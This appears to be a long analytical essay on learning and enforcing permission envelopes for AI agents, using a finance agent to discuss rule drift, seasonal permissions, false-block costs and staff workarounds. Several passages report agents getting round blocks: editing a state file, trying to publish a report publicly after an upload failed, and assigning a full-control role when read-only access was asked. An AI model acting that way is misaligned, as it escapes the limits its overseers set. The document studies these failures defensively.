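| Identity | The same file until the next update | The tool stays the same, but its arguments change with almost every call |
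| Who vouches for it | A publisher, through a signature | Nobody, unless the user or the owner of the data does |
| Does context matter? | Allowlists mostly ignore it | The same payment can be correct on Monday and fraudulent on Tuesday |
| When a block occurs | Usually before any work begins | Often in the middle of a task |
| What follows a block | The person asks for help, gives up or uses another device | The agent may try again or use another tool within seconds |

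A hash rule for agents would allow only exact repetitions of past requests. It would block the payment of every new invoice but approve a second payment of an old one, for the same amount and to the same account, which is probably a mistake. A rule that allows every use of the payment tool, much as an ordinary allowlist allows a whole program, would allow the theft of 18,400 francs. Useful rules for agents have to lie between these extremes. Experience with allowlisting is little help in choosing them, because programs rarely require such a choice.

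Attacks that use only approved software pose a version of this problem for program allowlists. Many of them use legitimate administrative tools that can also do damage. ASD calls the technique "living off the land", and it is one reason level 2 requires Australian agencies to block a list of programs. Office computers also face other kinds of attack, but a hijacked agent usually has only the tools its owner gave it, so practically every attack through an agent is of this kind. Checking which tool an agent uses therefore gives much less protection than checking which programs a computer runs.

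The closest equivalent of a publisher's signature may be a record that someone other than the agent controls. If the finance department keeps the list of approved suppliers and the agent can't change it, the company can use the list to approve payments much as it would use signatures to approve programs. The company could also trust a procedure, as Google trusts certain compilers. For example, it could let the agent post any closing entries generated by the accounting system's own routine. This would allow a year-end close even if the log had never contained one. But as with a trusted compiler, anyone who can tamper with the procedure's inputs can get its outputs approved.

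Voting transfers badly to AI agents. A vote in Upvote is useful because each voter is a separate person who might notice something wrong. If 20 copies of the same agent ask for the same new permission, they probably share a model and instructions, and may have made the same mistake. The company should count them as one request, and only people should be able to approve it. A person should also have to confirm requests under CISA's user bypass, because if the agent can confirm its own request, the stage is no different from monitoring.

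Agents can also retry much faster than people, which can make counts of blocked requests during a rollout misleading. A person who can't open a program might try three times and then call the support desk. An agent could send the same blocked request hundreds of times in a few minutes, flooding the support desk with alerts and making one missing rule look like a general failure. Combining repeated attempts into a single alert and counting blocked tasks instead of blocked requests would avoid both problems.

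An agent may also get around a block by taking another action that the envelope permits, just as Praetorian's employees might have moved to their own laptops. In the stress test of Claude Code, some agents edited a system's state file when they couldn't find the proper command. Such a workaround doesn't appear in the count of blocks, and may even make the rollout look successful, because the task gets done and nobody complains. A company that starts blocking should therefore also watch the requests that the envelope allows. If the finance agent edits many more files in the week after the company restricts its payment tool, someone should find out why.

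## Updating the envelope once it is enforced

An envelope needs regular updates because the company takes on new suppliers, moves folders and replaces models. The company can repeat the learning step every few months with a fresh log, but once the envelope blocks requests, it also limits what can appear in that log.

### How enforcement distorts the log

Before enforcement, a log of successful requests includes nearly everything the agent tried to do, but afterwards it includes only what the envelope allowed. If the company relearns a list of request types from successful requests alone, the new envelope can't contain anything the old one blocked. It also loses every type that didn't come up in the latest logging window, so with each update the envelope either stays the same or shrinks.

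In monitoring mode, a request type that skipped one window would return to the envelope after its next use. Under enforcement, one missed window removes it for good. Suppose the company relearns the finance agent's envelope every 90 days, and a certain type comes up at random, $\lambda$ times per window on average. The type appears in any one window with probability $1-e^{-\lambda}$. It is still in the envelope after four updates, or about a year, only if it appeared in all four windows:

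$$\Pr(\text{still allowed}) = (1-e^{-\lambda})^4.$$

| Average uses in 90 days | Chance of appearing in one window | Chance of still being allowed after four updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% |
| 2 | 86% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

Within a year, the agent would probably lose a permission that it needs about once a quarter. The company would still measure 100% coverage, because it would be replaying successful requests against the same envelope that had allowed them.

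A log of blocked requests can help correct the envelope only while people keep making those requests. After the agent fails twice to issue a refund, an accountant may start issuing refunds by hand, or a developer may add an instruction telling the agent not to try. The number of blocked refunds in the log then falls to zero, just as it would if the company had stopped giving refunds.

### What the company needs to record

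To avoid this, the company has to keep more than a list of successful calls.

| Record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, with the task it belongs to | The requests that never succeeded, and the work they held up |
| Every denial, with the rule or reviewer responsible | Which rule to correct |
| Abandoned tasks, and tasks that people took back from the agent | Work that no longer produces any requests |
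| Later approvals, with the approver, the reason and the end date | Evidence that a blocked request was legitimate |

An attempted request isn't enough to show that the work is legitimate, because a hijacked agent makes attempts too. When the company relearns the rules, it can count an approved request as legitimate but should treat a denied request that nobody reviewed as unknown. It could also allow a small random sample of low-risk requests that the envelope would normally block, such as lookups of unfamiliar suppliers, so that the log includes some of this work.

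Ready-made usage reports can make these categories hard to tell apart. Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports when each account last tried to use a service, but that attempt may have been denied. Its separate report on individual actions may omit an action because the account has no permission for it, so someone looking for false blocks could miss them there. AWS refers administrators to its full activity logs to find out whether a call succeeded.

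### How cloud providers find unused permissions

Cloud providers have offered tools for updating permissions for years, though mainly for removing them. AWS compares the permissions each account holds with its recorded activity and lists the ones the account hasn't used. According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, an administrator can set the window for this comparison from 1 to 365 days, with a default of 90. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a version with a fixed 90-day window. This version rechecks its findings daily and closes one when the account uses the permission again. It can also draft a replacement policy that keeps only the permissions the account has used.

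Google's Cloud IAM Recommender uses a machine-learning model to predict which unused permissions a person is likely to need. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, explain that it does this because 90 days of activity can miss infrequent jobs, or work that stopped while somebody was on holiday. The model learns which permissions people tend to use together and which ones Google has grouped in its predefined roles.

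The model probably helps least with the most unusual work. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* explains that, to protect privacy, Google removes usage patterns that are too rare across its cloud before training the model. The shared model therefore has no examples of a procedure that only one company uses.

Google doesn't apply these recommendations automatically, though customers can automate that step. Google says that it never recommends a role that lacks a permission used in the last 90 days, but that it can't guarantee its recommendations won't remove access somebody needs.

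Amazon researchers tested a more precise method in *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*. Their program rewrites an existing policy to be as narrow as possible while keeping its structure and allowing every successful request in the log. The new policy can never allow anything the old one forbade. Across 11 roles in Amazon accounts, each with three months of logs, the program removed an average of 76% of the permitted actions.

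To see whether the new policies were too narrow, the researchers learned them from the first part of each log and replayed the whole log. Policies learned from the first half allowed every request, but one role's policy learned from the first 10% allowed only 62%. In such cases, the early requests created resources or wrote data, while later ones deleted the resources or moved the data elsewhere. The finance agent could have the same problem if the company learned its rules while the agent was opening supplier accounts and enforced them when the agent had to close some.

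The test can't show what happens to annual work, because the learning and test requests came from the same three months. The researchers' example of a course's storage area illustrates the risk. The policy lets teaching assistants read any file there, but after a trial run the program restricts them to paths that begin with `plclass/fall/`. If the instructor creates a `spring` folder the next term, the assistants won't be able to open it.

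### Why an unused permission may still be needed

Over 90 days, corporate workers used less than 4% of the access they had, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). The report covers 2.4 million users of business applications, who together held 3.6 billion permissions.

Oso sells permission controls for AI agents, so it benefits if customers find this figure alarming, but its way of counting doesn't exaggerate the problem. It counts a permission as a type of action on a type of resource, so someone who may read 500 sales records has fully used that permission after reading one. Counting each record separately would normally give a lower share of permissions used.

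But the other 96% may not be safe to remove. In one of Oso's examples, a sales manager uses two of eight permissions in 90 days, to view and edit sales opportunities. The unused six include changing which salesperson covers which territory. A company might reassign territories only once a year, but somebody needs permission to do it.

By a rough calculation, a 90-day window may miss about 40% of the permissions a user exercises in a year. In the cloud logs that Sanders and Yue studied, the number of different actions per user grew roughly as the 0.36th power of the amount of activity. If permissions in business applications behaved the same way, a user would exercise about 1.65 times as many in a year as in 90 days. The average user in Oso's sample holds 1,500 permissions. A user who exercised 4% of them in 90 days would use 60 in that time and about 100 in a year.

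More than 90% of the removed permissions would still be unused after a year, so most removals would be right. But about 40 of the 100 permissions the person needed that year would be missing from the 90-day record. The growth rate comes from a few dozen people at one company, so these numbers are only illustrative.

### What happens to a yearly job after 90 idle days

Suppose the finance agent closes the books from 5 to 9 January, using permissions it needs for nothing else.

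| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 January | The agent finishes the close |
| 9 April | The permissions have been idle for 90 days, and the tool lists them as unused |
| 15 April | An administrator sees no recent activity and removes them |
| 5 January | The agent starts the next close, and the system blocks it |

Nobody has a reason to notice the mistake for almost nine months. By then, the administrator may have left or forgotten the change, and an "access denied" message doesn't show that the agent had this permission last year. Xu et al. (2017) found that administrators often respond to such denials by trial and error and introduce security mistakes, which they attribute partly to uninformative error messages. A better message would include the permission that the company removed, the date of removal and the person who can restore it. Otherwise, someone in a hurry on 5 January may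 give the agent access to the whole accounting system.

The company has several ways to prevent the block or make it less costly.

| Remedy | What happens to the next close | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A window of about 400 days | It runs | Permissions that nobody needs also last more than a year |
| Suspension instead of deletion | It stops until somebody restores the permissions | Somebody has to be available |
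| An exception declared by the owner | It runs | The owner has to remember the job, and may declare too much |
| Regular rehearsal | It runs | Rehearsals take time, and some actions aren't safe to rehearse |

A 365-day window is slightly too short. If the agent posts a currency adjustment on 5 January one year and on 12 January the next, 372 days pass, and the tool could list the permission as unused a week before the agent needs it. AWS keeps at least 400 days of history on the services each account has tried to use, which is enough for most annual jobs. The company could keep idle seasonal accounting permissions for 400 days and remove other idle permissions after 90.

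Suspending an idle rule instead of deleting it doesn't prevent the block, but makes the block easier to undo. Google Cloud recommends disabling an unused service account (an account for software) before deleting it. A re-enabled account still has all its permissions, whereas a new account with the same name starts without them. The equivalent for a learned envelope is to move an idle rule to an inactive list, along with its history and owner, so that a person can restore that exact rule instead of writing a broader one under pressure.

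To reveal an annual job, the suspension should last at least 13 months. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on disabling accounts, recommends waiting at least 24 hours to check for problems before deleting an account. That wait would reveal a daily job but not a year-end close. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*, an administrator can restore a deleted account for 30 days. If on 15 April the company deleted the account it uses for its yearly close, an administrator could restore it only until mid-May.

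An owner can also declare that the agent will need an idle permission. AWS's *Archive IAM Access Analyzer findings* gives the example of archiving a finding about an unused access key that "may still be necessary". AWS also lets administrators exclude tagged accounts from the analysis. The exclusion protects every permission the account holds, so if the finance agent used one account for all its work, a tag for the year-end close would also preserve permissions that nobody needs. Giving the close its own account would avoid this. The declaration should state when the job will next run, so that somebody can remove the declaration if the job never runs.

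Rehearsal is the only one of these remedies that also tests the procedure. Restoring a backup to a spare database every two months shows that the restore tool works and prevents a 90-day rule from treating the tool's permission as idle. However, the rehearsal must use the same permission as the real job, because rehearsing with a separate test account leaves the real account's permission unused.

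On Google's cloud, checking whether an account holds a permission counts as using it. A short script could therefore keep hundreds of permissions from being removed as unused, even if nobody rehearses the tasks that need them.

A combination makes sense for the finance agent. The accounting department can declare the close and have the permissions for it active only in January. Staff can rehearse the backup recovery. The foreign-currency refund comes up too rarely for a standing permission to save much work, so the agent can ask a person each time.

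### Predicting missing permissions from access logs

The company could also look for permissions that the agent will soon need but doesn't yet have. *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011) tested this idea with a system at Carnegie Mellon University that let people open doors with their phones. The log covered 10,911 attempts by 29 people to open 25 doors. On 212 occasions, a person had to wait while somebody changed the permissions. The median delay was 98 seconds, but 21 delays lasted more than an hour.

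The method looks for doors that the same people tend to open. If four of the five people who use a student office have also opened the nearby lab, it predicts that the fifth will need the lab too. It then asks someone who has granted similar access before, rather than granting access itself. If that person refuses, the rule behind the prediction loses points, and the system eventually stops using it.

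Bauer and colleagues replayed the log using these predictions. The system could have prevented 43% of the delays by asking up to two people about each prediction. It also predicted 58% of the access that owners hadn't yet set up but said in a questionnaire they were willing to grant. Three quarters of the correct predictions came more than a day before the person tried the door, so the owner would usually have had time to answer.

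Wrong suggestions also waste time. For example, if people who use a professor's office also use the nearest outside door, the system might ask the professor to admit everyone who uses that door. Owners took a median of 23 seconds to respond to a request. Preventing a typical delay saves 98 seconds of waiting, so one correct suggestion saves about as much time as four wrong ones waste. Bauer and colleagues estimated that the total time people spent on access, including time spent on wrong suggestions, would stay about the same.

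This calculation leaves out the risk of granting too much access. A suggestion counted as correct whenever the owner was willing to approve it, even if the person never used the door. At a company that also removed permissions after 90 days without use, the suggestion tool might keep adding permissions that the removal tool then took away.

The predictions also did little for rare access. Nearly all the delays they prevented were at the two fifths of doors that were most widely shared. The method could help a new AI finance agent at a subsidiary get the permissions that similar agents already use.

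### When an exception should become a rule

Suppose a person has approved a blocked request, and the same type comes up again. A permanent rule saves the cost of further reviews, but it also lets through any hostile request that a reviewer would have caught. If the type comes up $n$ times a year, a review costs $c$, and the agent makes $h$ hostile requests of that type a year, each doing harm $H$, then the rule is worthwhile when

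$$n\,c > h\,H\,(1-m),$$

where $m$ is the share of hostile requests that the reviewer would have missed anyway.

Suppose the envelope blocks 500 supplier lookups a year because they happen in the evening. If each review costs 1 franc, a rule that allows these lookups without review saves 500 francs a year. If each hostile lookup does 50 francs of harm and a hurried reviewer misses 86% of them, the rule pays off unless there are more than about 70 hostile lookups a year.

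The foreign-currency refund comes up every other year, and checking it with the supplier by phone costs 10 francs, so a rule allowing it without the call would save only 5 francs a year. A wrong payment costs 18,400 francs, and the call would catch 95% of them. The rule would lose money if the agent attempted even one fraudulent payment of this type in 3,500 years. The company should keep asking a person about the refund, however many times people have approved it.

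Software can suggest which exceptions to consider. Bauer and colleagues describe PRIMA, a system for hospitals that picks out frequent exceptions and leaves an administrator to decide whether each one reveals a missing rule. At the Portuguese hospital, it might have flagged the doctors who kept overriding a warning so they could read tests they had ordered themselves. Adding rules for frequent exceptions saves the most reviews, but the administrator also has to consider the harm each rule could allow.

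An exception made for one person can unexpectedly spread to others. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two people who usually open the same doors. If one of them gets temporary access to a third door, their method may suggest the same access for the other. They propose either discarding old records or waiting until the first person has used the door several times before suggesting it, though waiting also delays useful suggestions.

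An approval may depend on conditions that later change. Zhou and Zhang warn that an approval can stop being valid before a delayed action is carried out, for example when a contact's details change while a message is waiting to go out. If the finance agent prepares a payment on Friday and the supplier reports a stolen account on Saturday, the system should check again before it sends the money on Monday. A permanent rule should also keep the conditions that made the original request acceptable, such as the amount and the approved account.

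Without such limits, repeated approvals can widen the envelope until it restrains very little. If the finance agent's company turned every legitimate blocked request into a permanent rule, the envelope would grow from 400 types to about 870 in two years, according to the earlier projection. It could grow much faster if people approved broad rules to avoid further prompts, and a single rule allowing payments to any account would do more damage than hundreds of narrow ones.

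A mistaken approval does more harm if it becomes a rule. When a tired reviewer approves one fraudulent payment, the company loses that payment, but with a rule in place, nobody reviews the next one. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent make small, plausible payments to a new account until somebody adds a rule for it, and then requesting a larger payment.

Agents tend to accumulate permissions over time, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*. It recommends sending an alert immediately whenever an agent's permissions change, and reviewing agents more often if they can do more harm. It also recommends human reviews because usage data can't show whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work.

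The company can test each update before it takes effect by replaying two sets of saved requests against the new rules. The first set contains requests that the envelope must allow, including last January's close and the latest backup rehearsal, and the second contains requests that it must block or send to a person, such as payments to unlisted accounts. The test requests have to come from outside the current log, because a log recorded under the old envelope may no longer contain the close.

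## Who bears the cost of a false block

An earlier calculation put the cost of wrongly refusing the finance agent's 18,400-franc payment at 200 francs, but that figure doesn't show who pays. Much of the cost falls on people who didn't write the rule and can't change it, which affects how strict the rules become and how staff respond when a rule stops their work.

### One late refund

Suppose the payment is a genuine refund to a Swiss supplier. The agent tries to make it at eleven on a Thursday night, as one of several jobs it runs unattended, and the envelope blocks it. On Friday the accountant who ordered the refund contacts the support desk, which passes the case to the security team that wrote the rule. The security team phones the supplier to check the account number and allows the payment, which goes out on Monday. The table uses invented times and a rate of 60 francs an hour for everyone's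 work.

| Who pays | What the block costs them | Francs |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant | 40 minutes of explaining and chasing | 40 |
| The agent's operator | An hour to find out which jobs stopped and restart them | 60 |
| The support desk | 15 minutes on the ticket | 15 |
| The security team | 30 minutes to check the payment | 30 |
| The supplier | Three days without the money, at 5% interest a year | 8 |

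The security team bears about a fifth of the 153 francs. The supplier's share is only three days' interest, but a supplier who needed the money for Friday's wages would lose far more. The same is true of a customer waiting for a refund.

After a false block, the work may be delayed, go to waste, stop for good or continue by another route, and each outcome leaves different traces.

| Outcome | Example | What the company's records contain |
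|---|---|---|
| Delay | The supplier gets the money on Monday | A ticket with opening and closing times |
| Lost work | The agent has to repeat the seven other steps of the task | Two runs where one would have been enough |
| Abandoned work | The accountant stops sending refunds of less than 50 francs | A denied request, then nothing |
| Workaround | The accountant pays the supplier with a colleague's login | A successful payment in the colleague's name |

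A company that counts support tickets will therefore mostly find delays. Abandoned work is the hardest to measure because, as at the Portuguese hospital, a log doesn't show whether the people who gave up had a legitimate need.

Blocks cause longer delays when nobody is watching the agent. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro has agents work on research overnight and return finished code changes by morning. If a rule stops one of these agents at eleven at night, the agent may wait ten hours for an answer that someone could give in a minute.

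Anthropic also reports one of the few figures on output. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, developers who approve actions by hand would be losing a fifth of their potential output. But the people who chose the mode may already have been more productive or had more routine work. Anthropic gives no before-and-after comparison of the same people, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. The figure also reflects all the prompts that auto mode removes, not just false blocks.

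A company could get better evidence by switching a randomly chosen half of its teams to auto mode a month before the rest. Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, could have done this.

### How an average can hide a team

Suppose a small international team made 500 of the finance agent's 10,000 logged requests, including 60 of the 150 one-off types behind its missing mass of 1.5%, and shares no request types with the rest of the company. The separate estimates are

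$$\frac{60}{500} = 12\% \quad\text{for the team}, \qquad \frac{90}{9{,}500} \approx 0.9\% \quad\text{for everyone else}.$$

The team makes 5% of the requests but can expect 40% of the blocks. The 1.5% block rate is correct as an average over all requests, but it describes neither the team nor everyone else. If everyone else's workload doubled and their block rate stayed the same, the average would fall to 1.2%, but the team would have as many blocked requests as before.

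If the groups share request types, the company should count a type as one-off only if it appears once in the whole log. A request that is rare for the international team may be routine in another department, in which case a shared envelope already allows it.

A minimum count widens the gap. Suppose the company keeps only types that appear at least three times, and the rare types divide between the groups as follows:

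| | International team | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen once | 60 | 90 |
| Types seen twice | 20 | 40 |
| Types seen three times | 10 | 25 |
| Requests blocked with no minimum count | 12% | 0.9% |
| Requests blocked with a minimum count of three | 26% | 2.6% |

If each task makes eight requests and blocks are independent, the minimum count would interrupt 91% of the team's tasks and 19% of everyone else's. If the blocked requests filled whole tasks instead, those figures would fall to 26% and 2.6%.

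The filter works against small groups because it counts uses without adjusting for how many requests each group makes. A request type that makes up 0.4% of the team's requests comes up twice on average in the observation window, so it has a 68% chance of falling short of the three uses needed to pass. A type with the same share of everyone else's requests comes up 38 times on average and is practically certain to pass.

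Reviewing the discarded types by hand doesn't automatically correct this. If a reviewer approved the international team's 80 discarded types, its block rate would fall from 26% to 12%, preventing about 70 blocks per 10,000 company requests, or 0.9 per type approved. Approving the other group's 130 discarded types would prevent about 155 blocks, or 1.2 per type. A reviewer who wanted to prevent as many blocks as possible in limited time would therefore review the international team's types last.

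### Who is likely to have unusual work

Specialists are the best-documented case, as software developers' experience with program allowlists showed. Universities have similar trouble with research and teaching staff. EDUCAUSE (2022), an association for technology in higher education, quotes an institution that uses software to approve installations so that staff don't need administrator rights. This hasn't worked in every situation, so staff can still apply for those rights with a justification. The number of institutions planning stricter rules and the number planning weaker ones had both risen since the previous survey.

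Specialists may also wait longer for a correction. CISA expects an organisation to have fewer people skilled in unique or custom systems than in common ones, so the international team could have more blocks than other teams and fewer people who understand them.

New employees have little history for a system to learn from. Wu and colleagues' permission predictor was less accurate for people with no recorded decisions, but that result doesn't give a false-block rate for new employees.

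The argument that small offices face more false blocks is mainly arithmetic. They make fewer requests, so a minimum count applied to every office discards a larger share of their work. A blocked office in another time zone may also have to wait for headquarters to open. No published study appears to have compared how often learned envelopes block small and large offices.

People who use assistive technology may also be blocked more often. AgentGuardian's example policy limits the length of an input, and a person who dictates instructions may produce longer text than one who types. This effect is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it. A company should be able to check for it without recording who has a disability, by having volunteers rehearse ordinary tasks with screen readers and dictation before it enforces the rules.

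### Why rule-writers may accept too many blocks

The security team in the refund example wrote the rule but pays only a fifth of the cost when the rule is wrong. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth $B$ francs a year and causes false blocks that cost $C$. The company gains from the rule if $B > C$. If the security team bears a share $h$ of the harm and a share $s$ of the cost of the blocks, the team gains from the rule if

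$$hB > sC, \qquad\text{or}\qquad B > \frac{s}{h}\,C.$$

Let $s$ be 0.2, and let $h$ be 1 because managers hold the team responsible for any breach. A rule that prevents 12,000 francs of harm and causes 50,000 francs' worth of blocks then looks worthwhile to the team, because only 10,000 francs of the blocks' cost appears in its accounts. Even a careful team could therefore adopt the rule, although it costs the company 38,000 francs more than it saves.

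*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes the related argument that people who give security advice to internet users place no value on those users' time. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so a precaution that takes each user more than about one second a day takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every case.

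At the time, Herley put US losses from phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, at about $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Banks seemed to reimburse nearly all of it. On those figures, users had good reason to ignore advice that took more than a few minutes a year. The side effects of security could be expensive for banks too. If 10% of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million.

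For the finance agents, the envelope blocks about 170 legitimate requests for each hostile one. If every false block cost 153 francs, as the refund did, stopping one hostile request would cost about 25,500 francs, more than the 18,400 francs a thief might take. If someone could settle each block in a minute, the cost would be about 170 francs. Whether the envelope is worth having can therefore depend more on the cost of handling each block than on the envelope's coverage.

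Users can ignore advice, but when a rule is enforced they can only comply, give up or find a way round it. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the burdens and benefits of complying for them personally, and on the perceived burdens and benefits for the organisation. The researchers suggest treating people's willingness to comply as a limited budget that managers have to spend carefully. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the point at which people stop complying also varies with the organisation's culture, how visible monitoring is and how consistent sanctions are.

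The burden also varies between people and over time, as Sasse noted in remarks reported in *Human factors* (2009). An accountant who is blocked once a year may patiently explain the request, but someone on the international team who is blocked several times a week may have no patience left for the next block or for an unrelated security rule. Seventeen interviews can't show how much patience people have, but they give a plausible reason why later false blocks do more harm than earlier ones.

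Defenders of strict rules can reply that a breach also harms people who never chose the risk. If the accountant skips a check and the agent pays a thief, the accountant isn't the one who loses 18,400 francs. If a hijacked agent leaks the supplier's bank details, the supplier is harmed despite having no say in the envelope. Herley's users could ignore phishing advice at little cost to themselves partly because banks covered the losses, so ignoring it made sense for them but wasn't necessarily best for everyone.

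Past losses can also understate a rule's value. Many users and banks were already taking precautions in 2009, so the 33 cents is an upper limit on the value of additional advice, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone dropped those precautions. Similarly, a company that has enforced an envelope for two years without a theft can't tell from that record whether the envelope prevented any. An average loss also doesn't describe a rare breach that could ruin a small supplier.

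This reply is a good reason not to let blocked users write their own rules, but it doesn't justify ignoring the harm that blocks do. The accountant ignores the supplier's risk for much the same reason that the security team ignores the accountant's lost time, and the company needs to count both.

### How staff get around access rules

*Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012), a doctoral thesis, provides the most detailed evidence on how people respond to blocks. It analyses interviews with 118 employees at a multinational company. Of these employees, 75 mentioned problems with permissions, and the interviews contained 58 mentions of getting around the controls. Bartsch and Sasse also published the study as *How users bypass access control*.

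| Way round the control | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Sharing a password | 21 |
| Sending a document by email or on a disc | 12 |
| Using a private device | 6 |
| Exploiting a technical loophole, such as renaming a file | 6 |
| Asking a colleague to do the task | 3 |
| Other methods | 10 |

In the "other" group, one team kept spare accounts ready for temporary staff. Employees also described using someone else's password while they waited for their own, so the practice particularly affects new staff. Employees went around the rules mainly because permissions were restrictive and changing them took effort or time. One employee said a change could take months.

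These are mentions by volunteers, not a representative count of employees, and Bartsch warns against reading them as frequencies. The interviewers asked about experience with security policies in general and didn't press people to admit violations, so interviewees probably left out some workarounds.

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed what appears to be the same set of interviews and found that 108 of the 118 employees took steps to protect information. Some who thought they couldn't follow the official rule devised their own precautions, which the researchers call shadow security. Managers usually couldn't see these precautions. Employees were willing to report problems with the rules, but the company seemed to ignore the reports.

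With an AI agent, a workaround can also distort the data used to learn the next envelope. If someone on the international team runs blocked jobs through an account in the domestic department, the log records them as successful requests from that department. The international team's block rate falls, and the domestic envelope expands to include foreign payments, while the international team's envelope still lacks them.

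An agent could also respond to a false block by trying another route, which can be much riskier than the first. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped the attempt. The upload may have failed for a reason unrelated to permissions.

Bartsch recommends that companies say which workarounds are acceptable and monitor how often people use them. For the refund, the company could let the accountant make the payment directly through the bank if a second person signs. The supplier then gets the money on time, nobody shares a password, and the company has a record of the work the envelope blocked.

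### Local approvers and hurried fixes

Letting each team decide on its own requests can shorten the wait. The company in Bartsch's study used both a central and a local system for sharing documents. For the older shared folders, employees filled in a form that their manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. With Microsoft SharePoint, they clicked a link that sent an email to whoever managed that team's site.

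| | Shared folders (central) | SharePoint (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions linked to slow or unclear procedures | 59 | 29 |
| Mentions linked to poor decisions | 9 | 23 |

The counts include both the problems and their effects, and Bartsch doesn't adjust them for how much people used each system. Still, they fit the explanations the employees gave. Local approvers were quicker, but some lacked training, and some had the job only because they were good with computers. A few also mentioned that refusing a colleague was unpleasant. In the inequality above, a local approver has a large $s$ and a small $h$, because the approver has to face the annoyed colleague while most of the harm from a breach falls elsewhere. Local control can therefore make rules too loose for much the same reason that central control makes them too strict.

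Technical administrators also tend to loosen rules too far when they correct a denial. Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Multiview* that administrators introduced a security mistake in 38.1% of the cases that Xu et al. studied in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). In one Apache web server case, the most popular forum answer was to switch off access control entirely.

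Over-granting persists because it causes no immediate trouble. Shen and colleagues note that users tell administrators when a system denies them access but rarely complain about having too much. An administrator can close the ticket as quickly by giving the finance agent control of the whole accounting system as by adding only the missing permission, and the accountant will be equally satisfied.

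If the company's fixes went wrong at the rate in that research, about 19 of 50 corrections to the envelope would grant excess permissions. The international team has 40% of the blocks, so it would receive a larger share of these faulty corrections than its size suggests. It could go from having too few permissions to having the broadest in the company.

Multiview, a tool built by Shen and colleagues, tries out changes to a system's settings and lists several ways to allow the denied request, each with as few new permissions as possible. It also shows what else each change would allow. In a test with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students on five real problems, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%, and people diagnosed the problem 62% faster. The test was small, and the participants weren't under pressure from a colleague waiting for a payment. But the result suggests that administrators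 can be quicker and more careful if they see the consequences of a fix before they choose it.

An agent asked to make the fix may still grant too much access. In another incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but the classifier caught the mismatch.

### Ways to share the cost more fairly

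Four remedies address different parts of the problem. Nobody seems to have tested them against each other for AI agents, so the comparison below is based on how each would work.

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block rates by group | Managers can see which teams the average hides | Small samples give unreliable rates |
| A time limit for appeals | Long waits become shorter | Reviewers approve requests without checking them |
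| A budget of exceptions for each team | Teams can continue some work without waiting | A fixed budget runs out when unusual work comes together |
| Charging review costs to the rule's owner | Rule-writers pay for false blocks | The owner discourages appeals or loosens the rule too far |

Reporting block rates by group takes the least work of these measures and makes the others easier to design. Each rate should come with a range to show how uncertain it is. If 20 of the international team's types appeared twice, the 95% range around its 12% would be about 8% to 16%, clearly worse than everyone else's 0.9%. For a team with only 50 requests, six blocks in a replay would also give 12%, but the range would be 5% to 24%. For a team that small, the company could combine several periods or talk to the team instead. It should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough ways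 of dividing the staff, some group will have a high rate by chance. A team may also have a low rate because people have stopped giving the agent work they expect it to block, so the company should ask what work they no longer give it.

A time limit deals with the delays that Bartsch's interviewees blamed for many workarounds. CISA advises organisations to decide how long they can allow between the first wrongful block and a rule change that prevents a repeat, and to check what support is available for round-the-clock work. Appeals and rule changes need separate limits. The company might have to answer the accountant's appeal within four hours but have a week to decide whether to change the rule.

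The company also has to decide what happens when the time limit on an appeal passes. Allowing the request automatically would let an attacker succeed by waiting, while refusing it automatically would leave the accountant blocked. It would be better to pass the appeal to a named person with the authority to decide. One of Bartsch's interviewees preferred the slower central system in one respect, because it provided a request number and someone to ring, whereas an email to a local approver could go unanswered for months. The company should also report the slowest appeals, since the median can be one hour even when a few people wait three weeks.

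A company could spare its teams some of these appeals by giving each one a quarterly budget of overrides and reviewing them afterwards. *Policy Override in Practice* (Bartsch, 2012) proposes letting users override restrictions in a controlled way, because strict limits get in the way of everyday exceptions to routine work. As with emergency access, only people, not agents, should be able to use the budget, and it shouldn't cover payments to unfamiliar accounts.

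Suppose the company allows 150 overrides for every 10,000 requests, one for each expected false block. If it divides them in proportion to each team's requests, the international team gets 7 or 8 for its 60 expected blocks, and everyone else gets more than 140 for 90. Dividing them in proportion to expected blocks would give the international team 60. Even 60 could run out in the first days of January if the team closes its books then, so seasonal jobs need a separate allowance.

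The most direct way to fix the incentive problem is to charge the security team for false blocks. In the refund example, the team already bears 30 of the 153 francs. A charge of about 120 francs per false block would make it bear the full cost, raising $s$ from 0.2 to 1, and a rule that cost more than it saved would no longer look worthwhile to the team. The money could pay for support staff or go to the departments that lost time.

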